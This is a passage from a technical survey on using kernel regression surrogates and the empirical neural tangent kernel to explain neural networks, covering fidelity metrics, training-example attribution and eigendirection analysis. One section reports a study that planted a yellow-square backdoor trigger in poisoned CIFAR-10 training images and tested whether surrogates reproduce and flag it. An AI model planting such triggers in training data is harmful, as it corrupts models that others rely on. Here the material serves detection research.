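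With the cosine-normalised trace kernel, Kendall's τ between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities for the correct class, computed over the test inputs, ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across eight combinations of network and dataset. Four combinations used small networks on two-class versions of standard image datasets, three used larger image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and one used the language model BERT-base, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The lowest value was for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and the highest was for a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing. If we ignore ties, the surrogates put between 85% and 94% of pairs of test inputs in the same order as the networks did.

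Engel and colleagues compared six kernels for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and for BERT. One of these, the embedding kernel, sums inner products of the outputs of several layers. "Shared errors" is the number of inputs that the network and its surrogate assign to the same wrong class, divided by the number that at least one of them gets wrong.

| Kernel | ResNet18: τ | ResNet18: shared errors | BERT: τ | BERT: shared errors |
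|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, cosine-normalised | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.67 |
| Trace, unnormalised | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.800 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Embedding | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The normalised trace kernel has the highest τ for both networks, and Engel and colleagues call it the most consistent performer. (Elsewhere they give its τ for BERT as 0.78, without explaining the difference.) But for BERT, ranking the kernels by their rate of shared errors nearly reverses the ranking by τ. The last-layer kernel has almost the lowest τ but the highest rate of shared errors. The best kernel therefore depends on whether the analyst cares about the network's degrees of confidence or its mistakes.

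Projection made the trace kernel hundreds of times faster to compute for ResNet18 and thousands of times faster for BERT. On one A100 processor, the ResNet18 calculation took 389 hours for the trace kernel, 1.12 hours for the projected version and 7.4 minutes for the projected pseudo-NTK. For BERT, the times were 1,200 hours, 22 minutes and 12 minutes. Projecting the trace kernel lowered τ by only 0.04 for ResNet18 and 0.01 for BERT.

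#### What a τ of 0.78 is worth

Engel and colleagues chose τ over the Pearson correlation because of a thought experiment. Two independent models are nearly always right on a two-class task. Their outputs cluster near 0 for one class and near 1 for the other, with random noise. Their Pearson correlation is close to 1, although they have nothing in common except being right. Half of all pairs of inputs contain one from each class, and both models order these the same way. The order of the other pairs depends only on the noise, so τ is about 0.5. In a second simulation, in which one model copies the other with added noise, τ is about 0.75.

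This scale applies to the probability of one fixed class, but the measured values of 0.70 to 0.88 are for the probability of each input's correct class. Accurate models give that probability values near 1 for inputs from both classes, so independent models would have a τ of about 0. Networks trained on the same data aren't independent, however, because the same images tend to be difficult for all of them. The relevant baseline is therefore τ between two networks trained separately on the same task. Engel and colleagues had 100 copies of each small network, trained from different random starts, but they don't report this comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much of a τ of 0.78 is specific to the network that supplied the kernel.

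The shared errors are more persuasive evidence of a match. ResNet18 misclassified 693 of the 10,000 test images (93.07% accuracy), and the trace-kernel surrogate misclassified about 723. Their shared-error rate of 0.75 means that the surrogate gave the same wrong class as the network on about 540 to 610 images. If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 50 images. The surrogate's training labels contained no information about which test images the network would get wrong. But another network trained on the same images would share some of these errors, so the shared-error rate also needs a baseline.

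#### The output fit that did worse

When Engel and colleagues refitted the surrogates to the network's outputs instead of the labels, τ fell in most cases. With the normalised trace kernel, it fell from 0.776 to 0.442 for ResNet18 and from 0.809 to 0.50 for BERT. For ResNet18, τ stayed at 0.63 with the last-layer kernel and rose from 0.407 to 0.671 with the projected pseudo-NTK. Engel and colleagues suggest that fitting to the labels works better because it solves the same optimisation problem as training the network.

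The last-layer result suggests that this doesn't contradict the argument for fitting outputs. With logits as targets, squared error and an unnormalised last-layer kernel, a fit to 50,000 training images should recover ResNet18's final layer and give a τ of 1. The value of 0.63 therefore has to come from some other feature of the procedure, such as the cosine normalisation, the form of the targets or an optimiser that stopped too soon. Engel and colleagues describe the targets only as the network's output, so it isn't clear whether they used logits. The experiment shows that an output fit doesn't guarantee fidelity if the other conditions for it aren't met. It doesn't show that kernel ridge regression on logits would do worse than a label fit.

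#### Poisoned data

Engel and colleagues also tested a network with a planted backdoor. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels to a class they chose. The trained network then assigned that class to new images with a yellow square. They fitted surrogates to the poisoned training set and tested them on clean test images and on copies with the square added. Separately, they flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of the five training images most similar to it were poisoned.

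| Kernel | τ, clean images | τ, poisoned images | Accuracy on poisoned images minus the network's (points) | Flagged images that were poisoned | Poisoned images that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, cosine-normalised | 0.643 | 0.569 | +0.09 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Trace, unnormalised | 0.344 | 0.125 | +0.13 | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Projected trace | 0.565 | 0.418 | +1.3 | 99.99% | 99.97% |
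| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.554 | 0.665 | −1.3 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.430 | 0.261 | −13.98 | 99.71% | 100% |
| Last-layer | 0.552 | 0.454 | −81.25 | 1.65% | 50.61% |

Accuracy on poisoned images must mean the share assigned to the planted class here, because a gap of 81 points is possible only if the network scores above 81%. The last-layer surrogate therefore failed to reproduce the backdoor on at least 81% of the poisoned images. An ordinary test set would not have exposed this failure, because the surrogate's accuracy on clean images was only 3.5 points below the network's. Checking τ would not have exposed it either, because τ on poisoned images was higher for this surrogate than for the projected trace kernel's surrogate, which did follow the backdoor. The last-layer surrogate ranked the images somewhat as the network did, but its scores were on the wrong side of the decision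 boundary.

The flagging test uses only the kernel's similarities, so it doesn't depend on the surrogate's weights or predictions. With the unnormalised trace kernel, the test found nearly every poisoned image, even though the surrogate had a τ of only 0.125 on them. Success at finding related training examples is therefore not evidence that the surrogate matches the network.

### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

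A surrogate can be as accurate as the network without making the same predictions, since two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. Many studies of trained kernels nevertheless report only that regression with the kernel is about as accurate as the network. Vyas and colleagues, for example, found accuracies very close to the network's when they fitted a trained kernel to the network's training images. In the kernel comparison above, every surrogate's accuracy was within about 0.6 points of the network's, while τ ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Across the eight networks, the surrogate with the highest τ also had the largest gap in accuracy, 2.2 points.

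*Gradient Kernel Regression* (Calder, 2021) gives an extreme case of a mismatch between regression and network. Calder trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. After each pass through the training data, he computed the network's cosine-normalised empirical NTK and fitted a regression to the labels, using similarities to 100 of the images. Before any training, the network was right 50% of the time and the regression 99%. During training, the network's accuracy rose to about the regression's level, which hardly changed.

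At the start, the regression and the network agreed on only 49% to 51% of the test images, so the regression was useless as a description of the network even though it classified the images very accurately. By the end, both were about 99% accurate, but the regression's accuracy was still not evidence of a connection between them, because it would have been the same whatever the network had learned.

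In a second experiment, Calder added two new layers to a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large image collection, and trained only those layers to tell birds from cats. The regression was again more accurate than the network. The regression's accuracy was highest when the new layers still had their random starting values, and fell with training. Calder suggests that the kernel's power may come entirely from the network's architecture. The digits experiment fits that idea, though many kernels can easily separate 1s from 7s. The second experiment supports it less, because the lower layers supplied features learned in earlier training.

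A similar doubt applies to regression tasks. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared kernel regression using the theoretical tangent kernel with regression using a Gaussian process kernel that doesn't account for training, and found very similar prediction errors. Kernels with quite different interpretations can perform equally well, so the error alone isn't evidence for either interpretation.

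Some kernels predict better than the network. Long found this for much of training, and it necessarily means that the two models disagree on some inputs. An analyst can also tune a kernel for accuracy directly. The Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator (KARE) predicts the test error of kernel ridge regression from the training data alone. In the notation used here, it is

n‖α‖²/(tr (K + λI)⁻¹)²

where α holds the example weights and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the average squared leave-one-out error, except that it replaces each example's diagonal entry of (K + λI)⁻¹ with the average entry. In 2025, researchers adjusted networks' parameters to minimise KARE for the tangent kernel instead of minimising the usual training loss. Regression with the tuned kernels matched or beat both the ordinarily trained networks and regression with those networks' own kernels.

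This tuning makes a kernel better at predicting labels, which is a different aim from imitating a network. If the targets are F(X) instead, the same formula estimates the squared difference between the surrogate and the network. In the two-point example from the section on targets, KARE at λ = 0 is 2.25 for the labels and 0.28 for the network's outputs, so the kernel is much better suited to the network than to the labels.

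### Control comparisons

A fidelity score is hard to interpret on its own, so an analyst should also compute it for surrogates with kernels that are expected to do worse. All the surrogates should be fitted to the same examples and network outputs, with λ chosen separately for each kernel. Repeating the fits on several random fitting sets shows whether the differences between kernels are larger than the sampling noise.

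#### The kernel at initialization

One control is to refit the surrogate using the kernel from the network's random starting parameters. If this surrogate matches the trained network's outputs as well as the one using the trained kernel, the match doesn't depend on anything the kernel gained in training, and the analyst shouldn't present the kernel's similarities between inputs as learned. If the original starting parameters are lost, a new random initialization of the same architecture will do.

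Kaplan and colleagues used this control in their superconductor study, but with measured temperatures as targets. The untrained kernel's mean error was 21.7 kelvin, about ten times the trained kernel's, which looks like the opposite of Calder's result. However, the untrained kernel may have had an unsuitable ridge or numerical problems. The study lists an average temperature of 17.5 kelvin. If that is the average for the same compounds, predicting 0 for every compound would give a mean error of about 17.5 kelvin. A large enough ridge pushes all predictions close to 0, so a well-chosen λ should have done at least about that well. Training probably did improve the kernel, but if the control was badly fitted, the comparison overstates the improvement.

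#### A kernel from another network

The analyst can train a second network, B, with the same architecture and data but a different random initialization, then use B's kernel to fit the outputs of the original network, A. If B's kernel predicts A's outputs as well as A's own kernel does, the surrogate describes what such networks have in common. That may be worth knowing, but the analyst can't use the surrogate to explain a peculiarity of A.

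Comparing the outputs of A and B directly also helps. Suppose τ between them is 0.75 and A's surrogate has a τ of 0.78 with A. The surrogate is then hardly a better model of A than B is, even though B is just an unrelated copy of the same design. If τ between A and B is only 0.4, the same 0.78 is strong evidence that the surrogate matches A in particular. The experiments by Engel and colleagues lack this baseline, which takes little extra computation for small networks.

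#### Inputs on which the network and the labels disagree

When the network classifies an input correctly, a surrogate can agree with it just by being correct too, so this agreement doesn't show that the surrogate reproduces the network's behavior. On inputs the network misclassifies, the analyst should record how often the surrogate chooses the network's wrong class, the correct class or a third class. If a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs tends to choose the correct class on these inputs, it is following the data more closely than it follows the network.

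A network with 99% accuracy misclassifies about ten of 1,000 test images, too few to compare kernels. The analyst can find more errors by running the network on a larger labelled set, or create them by planting a backdoor, as Engel and colleagues did. Planting a backdoor requires training a new network, so the result shows whether the method can detect a backdoor, not whether the original network has one. The analyst can also train a network on data where some labels are deliberately wrong in a consistent pattern, then check whether the surrogate matches the network on new inputs where the network repeats that pattern. Purely random label errors are less useful because they give the network no pattern to repeat.

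## Reading the weights on training examples

A surrogate's prediction for an input x is a sum with one term, αᵢk(x,xᵢ), for each example used to fit it, so an analyst can rank the examples by the size of their terms. A term is large only if the example has a large weight and resembles x. Tsai and colleagues call the weight αᵢ, which is the same for every input, the example's global importance, and the similarity k(x,xᵢ), which changes with x, its local importance. With several classes, each example has one weight per class.

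The sign of a term depends on both the weight and the similarity. In the surrogate for the quadratic neuron from the first section, the examples at x = 1 and x = −1 have the same positive weight, but their terms at x = 0 are 0.73 and −0.23. The example at x = −1 lowers the prediction even though its weight and its own output are positive, because its similarity to x = 0 is negative.

### What a weight measures

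With squared error and a positive ridge, the weights have the form already derived:

αᵢ = (F(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))/λ

The weight on xᵢ is the network's output at xᵢ minus the surrogate's output there, divided by the ridge λ. In the two-point case from the section on targets, the examples have similarity 0.5 and the network outputs 1 and 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the weights are about 0.885 and 0.052. The surrogate outputs about 0.911 and 0.495, so it falls short by about 0.0885 and 0.0052, a tenth of each weight.

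For any λ, αᵢ is the leave-one-out error at xᵢ multiplied by the i-th diagonal entry of (K + λI)⁻¹. This holds even at λ = 0, where the training error is zero and the weight can't be computed as that error divided by λ. The diagonal entry is large when a weighted sum of the other examples' features is close to the features of xᵢ. The largest weights therefore tend to go to examples that closely resemble others but have an unexpected output, such as a photograph that is similar to cat photographs under the kernel but that the network scores as a dog.

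In the two-point case at λ = 0, the weights are 1 and 0. A zero weight means only that the other examples already predict the network's output at that example, as x₁ does here for x₂. The output at x₂ still affects the fit, and if it had been 0.8, the weight on x₂ would have been 0.4. If the analyst drops x₁ from the fitting set, the weight on x₂ rises to 0.5 and x₂ alone determines every prediction.

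Duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppose the fitting set contains 100 copies of an image on which the network outputs 1, and λ is 0.1. If no other example resembles the image, each copy gets a weight of about 0.01, whereas a single copy would get 0.91. A ranking of individual images would put all 100 near the bottom, although their weights add up to about 1, slightly more than the single copy's. Adding up the terms of near-duplicates before ranking is safer.

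The weights also depend on the baseline. In the two-point case, the average output is 0.75. Subtracting it before the fit, as recommended in the section on computing the kernel, leaves targets of 0.25 and −0.25, and the weights at λ = 0 become 0.5 and −0.5. The example that had no weight now has as much as the other. The network is the same, but the terms now account for how far the output is from the average, so an analyst who reports weights should state which baseline they use.

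### The axioms behind the form

The theorem by which Tsai and colleagues arrive at terms of the form αᵢk(x,xᵢ) rests on five axioms. If s(i→x) is the share of the prediction at x that an explanation assigns to xᵢ, the axioms are:

- Continuity: a tiny change in x changes each share only slightly.
- Self-explanation: if xᵢ has no share in its own prediction, it has no share in any other.
- Symmetric zero: if two examples each have a share in their own prediction and s(i→j) is zero, then s(j→i) is zero too.
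- Symmetric cycle: around any loop of examples, the product of the shares is the same in both directions.
- Irreducibility: for any set of examples, the table of their shares in one another's predictions has a determinant of at least zero.

The cycle axiom allows each example to have a single weight. Suppose x₁ counts twice as much for x₂ as x₂ does for x₁, and x₂ counts twice as much for x₃ as x₃ does for x₂. Under the axiom, x₁ must then count four times as much for x₃ as x₃ does for x₁. This is reasonable if importance is a fixed property of an example, but Tsai and colleagues offer little other reason to accept it than an analogy with conservation laws.

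Training doesn't have to satisfy this axiom or the symmetric-zero axiom, because the tangent kernel changes as the network learns. If training uses xᵢ early, when the network treats it as unrelated to xⱼ, and uses xⱼ later, when the network treats them as similar, then xⱼ affects the output at xᵢ but not the other way round. An explanation that reflects this order has to be asymmetric. TracIn, an established attribution method, sums loss derivatives times tangent kernels over several saved states of the network. Tsai and colleagues treat it as an extension of their framework, because a sum over different kernels generally can't be written with one weight per example and one kernel.

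Two other axioms have technical problems. In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero until their input becomes positive, the gradient jumps when a unit switches on, so the empirical NTK isn't continuous in x. The irreducibility axiom is too strong as written. For a single example, the determinant is the example's share in its own prediction, αᵢk(xᵢ,xᵢ), so the axiom rules out negative weights, which the theorem is meant to allow and surrogates often have.

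The theorem also leaves the choice of kernel open, which matters more in practice. At λ = 0, the surrogate's prediction can also be written as Σᵢ cᵢF(xᵢ), with c = K⁻¹k(X,x). If a new input has similarity 0.8 to x₁ and 0.6 to x₂, the coefficients are 0.667 and 0.267, and multiplying them by the network's outputs gives shares of 0.667 and 0.133. The usual split gives 0.8 and 0. Both splits add up to the same prediction. If k is continuous, both also satisfy the axioms, because the coefficients cᵢ are values of a valid kernel, k(x,X)K⁻²k(X,x'), with the network's outputs as weights. The axioms therefore don't determine whether x₂ contributed to this prediction.

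### Representer points

The representer points of Yeh and colleagues were an early version of this kind of explanation. Their derivation takes two steps. Training minimises the average loss plus λ‖w‖², where w holds the last layer's weights for one class. When the gradient with respect to w is zero, w must equal Σᵢ αᵢh(xᵢ), where h(xᵢ) is the last layer's input and

αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂L/∂F(xᵢ)

Taking the inner product with h(x) gives the logit as a weighted sum of last-layer similarities. With cross-entropy, the loss derivative is the predicted probability minus the label, so each training example's weight is proportional to its label minus its predicted probability.

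When Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to a given network's outputs, the weight is instead the network's probability minus the refitted layer's, all divided by 2λn. As with squared error, the weight is a residual divided by a multiple of the ridge parameter.

Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive terms excitatory and those with negative terms inhibitory. In one test, a network trained to recognise animals misclassified 15 of 181 photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for the antelope class. Each of the four shows an antelope but is labelled as another animal in the picture, such as an elephant or a zebra. Yeh and colleagues conclude that these labels taught the network to suppress the antelope class when a larger animal is present.

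The weights can't establish whether that is true, because they come from a fit to the network's outputs that doesn't use the labels. A negative weight appears wherever the refitted layer gives the antelope class more probability than the network does, whatever the image's label is. To test the conclusion, someone would have to correct the four labels and retrain the network.

Weights derived from the original training loss do depend on the labels. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of cars and horses, trained a logistic regression on it, and simulated a person checking the examples with the largest weights first. This search found as many wrong labels as one guided by influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if training counted an example slightly more. With weights fitted to the network's outputs, the same search would look for examples whose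 outputs are hard to predict from the other examples, so it might miss a wrong label that the network has learned to ignore.

Representer points are much faster to compute than influence functions. On CIFAR-10, after a refit that took about seven seconds, computing them took 0.1 seconds per test image, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. But *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language processing, points out that representer points depend only on the final layer's representation, while influence functions use the whole model.

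### A Gaussian-process reading of the whole network

*Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (Immer, 2020) derives a similar sum that involves every layer. The paper replaces the trained network with its linear approximation around the final parameters θ and gives the parameters a Gaussian prior with precision δ, which corresponds to a squared penalty during training. This gives a Gaussian process whose kernel is the empirical NTK divided by δ. For a two-class network, the weight aᵢ on each training example is its label minus its predicted probability.

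Immer applied this to a small convolutional network that had learned to tell handwritten 4s from 9s using 3,000 images. The network classified all of them correctly, and no image had a weight larger than 0.2 in absolute value. The largest weights belonged to 4s that look like 9s and 9s that look like 4s. For two test digits the network misclassified, the most similar training image was one of these borderline cases, from the opposite class.

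However, the terms do not generally add up to the network's output. When training with the penalty has converged, δθ = Σᵢ aᵢ∇F(xᵢ). Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇F(x) and dividing by δ shows that the terms add up to θ·∇F(x). For the quadratic neuron, this is three times the output. The Gaussian process includes the difference, F(x) − θ·∇F(x), as its mean function, but Immer's formula for explaining predictions omits it. An output-fitted surrogate doesn't need this correction, because its weights are fitted to make the sum match F.

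### Testing the weights by deleting examples

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a network is to remove the example and retrain. Tsai and colleagues did this with small convolutional networks on two-class versions of four datasets, with about 6,000 training examples per class. For a given test input, each method ranked the training examples by how strongly they seemed to lower the network's score. Tsai and colleagues removed the top 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and measured how much the score rose in the retrained networks. They averaged the results over 500 pairs of a network and a test input for images, and 2,000 for text.

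The first comparison varied only the weights on the training examples and used the empirical NTK computed after training. A "tracked" weight is the sum of an example's loss derivatives over all the training steps that used it. Dashes mark fits that required too much computation.

| Source of the weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the network's outputs | 1.88 | 2.27 | – | – |
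| Loss derivatives after training | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Tracked through training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The output-fitted weights did far better than chance, so they contain information about causes. They did worst of the three, although on MNIST the 95% confidence intervals for the top two rows just overlap. Tsai and colleagues suggest that tracking works best because the loss flattens by the end of training and its derivatives become less informative. An example that the network got badly wrong at first may have changed the parameters a great deal, but the network's final output for it may not show this.

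The second comparison kept the tracked weights and varied the kernel. The influence-function kernel is ∇F(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇F(x'), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For the text datasets, Tsai and colleagues could compute it only for the last layer's parameters.

| Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
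| Empirical NTK at initialization | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| Empirical NTK halfway through training | 3.63 | 2.67 | 1.90 | 2.54 |
| Empirical NTK after training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Influence-function | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

On MNIST, the differences between kernels were within the margin of error. On CIFAR-10, the empirical NTK after training scored more than twice as high as the one before training, and clearly higher than the last-layer kernel. TracIn had the highest MNIST score of any method, 4.20, even though it generally doesn't have the form that the axioms require. On CIFAR-10 it scored 2.84, lower than the tracked weights with the final empirical NTK.

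These tests remove up to about 1,200 examples at once, so they measure the combined effect of a group chosen by ranking examples individually. A method that overlooks redundancy may choose many examples with overlapping effects. The scores also cover only examples that seemed to lower the prediction.

The weights describe the network's function, but they don't necessarily show how training on an example affected it. They depend only on the kernel and the outputs, so two networks that share both would have the same weights even if they had learned from different data. The fitting set may also include images that were not used in training, and these can have large weights even though they had no effect on the network.

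Even within the surrogate, an example's term can differ from the effect of deleting that example. In the two-point case at λ = 0, the term for x₁ at the new input is 0.8, the entire prediction. If the analyst deletes x₁ and refits, the prediction falls by only 0.5, because the term for x₂ rises from 0 to 0.3. Retraining the network without x₁ could have yet another effect, since it can also change the kernel.

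### Attribution in language models

Retraining a large language model for every question about its data is impractical, so most attribution methods for these models rely on similarity or on gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used loss gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training documents, while those that used different kinds agreed poorly. The pattern varied with the task but was stable across models.

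The result is still relevant to kernel surrogates, although none of the twelve methods fits weights to the model's outputs. One method compares final-layer states at a text's last token, which is close to using a last-layer kernel without the fitted weights. The gradient methods are closer to the empirical NTK. An analyst who switches from one kernel to the other should expect a different list of important documents, and agreement between methods wouldn't show that either list contains the documents that caused the model's output.

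*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model built so that its outputs can be traced to input tokens, concepts and training data. To diagnose an output, a user can retrieve similar training data, but similarity alone doesn't show that those texts caused the output. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) instead trains a text encoder so that similarity between its representations predicts influence. A kernel tuned this way may be better at finding causes, but it isn't necessarily suited to reproducing the model's outputs.

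Kernel ridge regression can address the causal question directly if each input represents a subset of the training tasks. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) uses a list of zeros and ones to record which tasks a model was trained on, and the target is the model's performance after training. The weights are again (K + λI)⁻¹F, but k now compares these subsets, so the surrogate predicts how the model would perform if some tasks were left out. To avoid training a model on every subset, Zhang and colleagues estimate every target from a linear approximation around the starting parameters.

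Each method's score is the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual results for random subsets of examples. For a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kernel surrogate scored 0.30, a linear surrogate 0.18 and influence functions 0.03. For the language model Qwen3-8B, the subsets were worked examples in the prompt, so the model did not need retraining. The kernel surrogate scored 0.37 on judging sentiment and 0.54 on a coin-flip puzzle, compared with 0.33 and 0.43 for the linear one. The kernel surrogate did better each time, but most of the correlations are still modest. In an easier two-class problem, influence-function estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the true effects of removing single examples, so how far an analyst can trust a causal estimate depends heavily on the task.

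### Why a short list of examples can mislead

Explanations by example usually show a handful of training images with the largest terms. This works if those images account for most of the prediction, but Engel and colleagues never found such a case in their label-fitted surrogates. They divided each class's constant equally among the training examples, so that the terms added up exactly to the surrogate's logit. The images with the largest terms contributed little compared with the many ordinary ones combined. They call a list of top images without the full distribution "potentially misleading as a form of explanation".

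Suppose 50,000 terms add up to a logit of 10, so the average term is 0.0002. Five images with terms 20 times the average would top many rankings, but together they would contribute only 0.02, or 0.2% of the logit.

The spread partly reflects the analyst's choices. Engel and colleagues attribute it to cosine normalisation, because the bulk of the terms varied much less with the unnormalised kernels. A list of top examples should therefore include the fraction of the total that they account for and the totals for each class. Engel and colleagues plot the average term from each class, which shows, for instance, whether the dog logit depends on dogs in general. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so the analyst should also add up their absolute sizes.

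### From examples to input features

For a person who wants to know which parts of the input mattered, rather than which examples, *Interpretable Kernels* (Groenen and Greenacre, 2025) rewrites a kernel model's predictions as a weighted sum of the original input features. If there are at least as many features as fitting examples, and the examples are linearly independent, this linear version reproduces the kernel model's predictions exactly on the fitting set.

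This exact match is weaker evidence than it seems, because with so many features a linear formula can reproduce any list of outputs on the fitting set, including random numbers. Groenen and Greenacre acknowledge that the kernel model and its linear version can disagree on new inputs. They tested the method on 179 apples, predicting sugar content from 255 measurements of reflected light. Both versions had the same error on the training apples, but the kernel model usually did better on new ones.

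When there are fewer features than examples, the linear version is only approximate. Groenen and Greenacre measure its quality by the fraction of the kernel matrix's total squared size that it retains. In a study that predicted Crohn's disease from 48 groups of gut bacteria in 975 people, this fraction was about 75%. Yet the kernel model misclassified 2.9% of the training samples, while its linear version misclassified 17.3%, close to the 16.9% for ordinary logistic regression. On new samples, the error rates were 16.3% for the kernel model, 20.0% for its linear version and 20.6% for logistic regression. The coefficients show which bacteria matter to a linear model, but they miss much of what the kernel model does differently.

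Yeh and colleagues keep the kernel model and look at one input at a time. Differentiating the surrogate with respect to the input gives

∇ₓg(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ∇ₓk(x,xᵢ)

The left side is a sensitivity map, which shows how much the prediction changes with each pixel. The right side divides that map among the examples. For a photograph of a zebra, the overall map concentrated on the head. The part from a training image that clearly showed a zebra's face was the most concentrated there, while the parts from less clear images highlighted the background more. The division is exact for the surrogate, but it describes only small changes to one input. It also requires a kernel that varies smoothly with x, so it suits the last-layer kernel better than the empirical NTK of a ReLU network, which jumps whenever a unit switches on.

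## Reading the kernel's main directions as features

A ranking of fitting examples identifies particular images or sentences, but the analyst still has to guess what they have in common. The analyst can look for patterns more directly in the eigendirections of the kernel matrix. Each eigendirection assigns a number to every fitting example, so the analyst can sort the examples by it and compare the two ends of the list.

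### Splitting a prediction by direction

Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigendirections of K, each scaled to length 1, with eigenvalues κ₁, κ₂, …. They are perpendicular to one another, so the network's outputs on the fitting set split into separate components of size cᵢ = uᵢ·F(X). The kernel also extends each direction to new inputs:

φᵢ(x) = k(x,X)uᵢ/κᵢ

On the fitting set, φᵢ takes the values listed in uᵢ. The surrogate becomes

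g(x) = Σᵢ [κᵢ/(κᵢ + λ)] cᵢ φᵢ(x)

with one term per direction instead of one per example. The bracket is the ridge factor from the first section. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split kernel predictions in the same way, with labels as targets and no ridge.

In the two-point example from the section on targets, the examples have similarity 0.5, and the new input has similarity 0.8 to one and 0.6 to the other. At λ = 0, the split is:

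| Direction | Eigenvalue | Share of the outputs (1, 0.5) | Term in the output fit | Share of the labels (1, −1) | Term in the label fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 90% | 0.7 | 0% | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 10% | 0.1 | 100% | 0.4 |

A direction's share is the fraction of the targets' squared size that lies along it. A ridge of 0.5 shrinks the terms of the output fit to 0.525 and 0.05.

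### Large directions and used directions

The labels in the table lie entirely along the direction with the smaller eigenvalue. Eigenvalues depend only on the kernel and the inputs, not on the targets. Ranking directions by eigenvalue may therefore give a very different order from ranking them by their share of the network's outputs.

For the empirical NTK, a larger eigenvalue κᵢ means that a small change to the parameters can add more of the pattern uᵢ to the outputs. If J is again the table of gradients and we move the parameters a small distance ε along Jᵀuᵢ, the outputs on the fitting set change by ε√κᵢ uᵢ. The share, not the eigenvalue, measures how much of the pattern the outputs already contain.

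Since F lies in the kernel's function space, cᵢ² can't exceed κᵢ‖F‖². A direction with a tiny eigenvalue can therefore contribute only a little to the output, but a huge eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that a direction contributes at all.

The shares, like the example weights, depend on the baseline. In the table, (1, 1) represents the average level. Once we subtract the average output, the remainder lies entirely along (1, −1), and the share of (1, 1) drops from 90% to zero. When all the entries of a kernel matrix are positive, its leading direction gives every example a number of the same sign and often reflects little more than this average, so it makes sense to subtract the average before computing shares.

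Tsilivis and Kempe used a second, related ranking, based on how often the sign of a single direction's term predicts the correct class on held-out images and whether it still does after small adversarial changes to the image. They used kernels of infinitely wide networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes. For the photographs, the fourth direction seemed to track an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Directions with large eigenvalues tended to still predict the class after the adversarial changes. But many other directions that predicted the class well looked random to people, so an analyst who kept only the readable ones would lose part of what the model relies on. For a surrogate, the same test should use the network's chosen class instead of the correct one.

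Those kernels didn't come from a trained network, yet some of their leading directions were readable. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) suggest why in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*. For kernels that don't change when all inputs are rotated together, such as the Gaussian kernel, they predicted the eigenvalues and eigendirections on several image datasets from the pixel covariance alone. The eigendirections are approximately polynomials in the data's principal components, which are the directions in which the images vary most. A polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the components it uses, times a constant that depends on its degree. The leading directions therefore follow whatever varies most in the images, whether or not it matters for the task. A trained network's kernel generally lacks this rotational symmetry, so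 the formula doesn't carry over. But since untrained kernels can also have readable directions, it is worth checking one before calling a direction learned.

### Addition modulo 29

Lin tested whether the leading directions of the empirical NTK, ranked by eigenvalue, match features known in advance. The experiments concern only the kernel. Lin does not claim the empirical NTK hypothesis, which says that regression with this kernel reproduces the network.

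The original version of October 2025 began with toy models of superposition, small networks that compress many features into fewer hidden dimensions. With 50 features, the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply at two points, one reflecting the number of features the network could reconstruct and the other the total number. The leading directions matched the features after Lin rescaled the gradients to account for the training loss weighting some features more than others. The 2026 revision replaces this test with one on a language model.

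Both versions include a small network that learned addition modulo 29, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 29. It has 512 hidden neurons with a quadratic response and trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. Networks like this often show grokking, in which they first get every training example right but fail on held-out examples, then later start to generalise, often quite suddenly.

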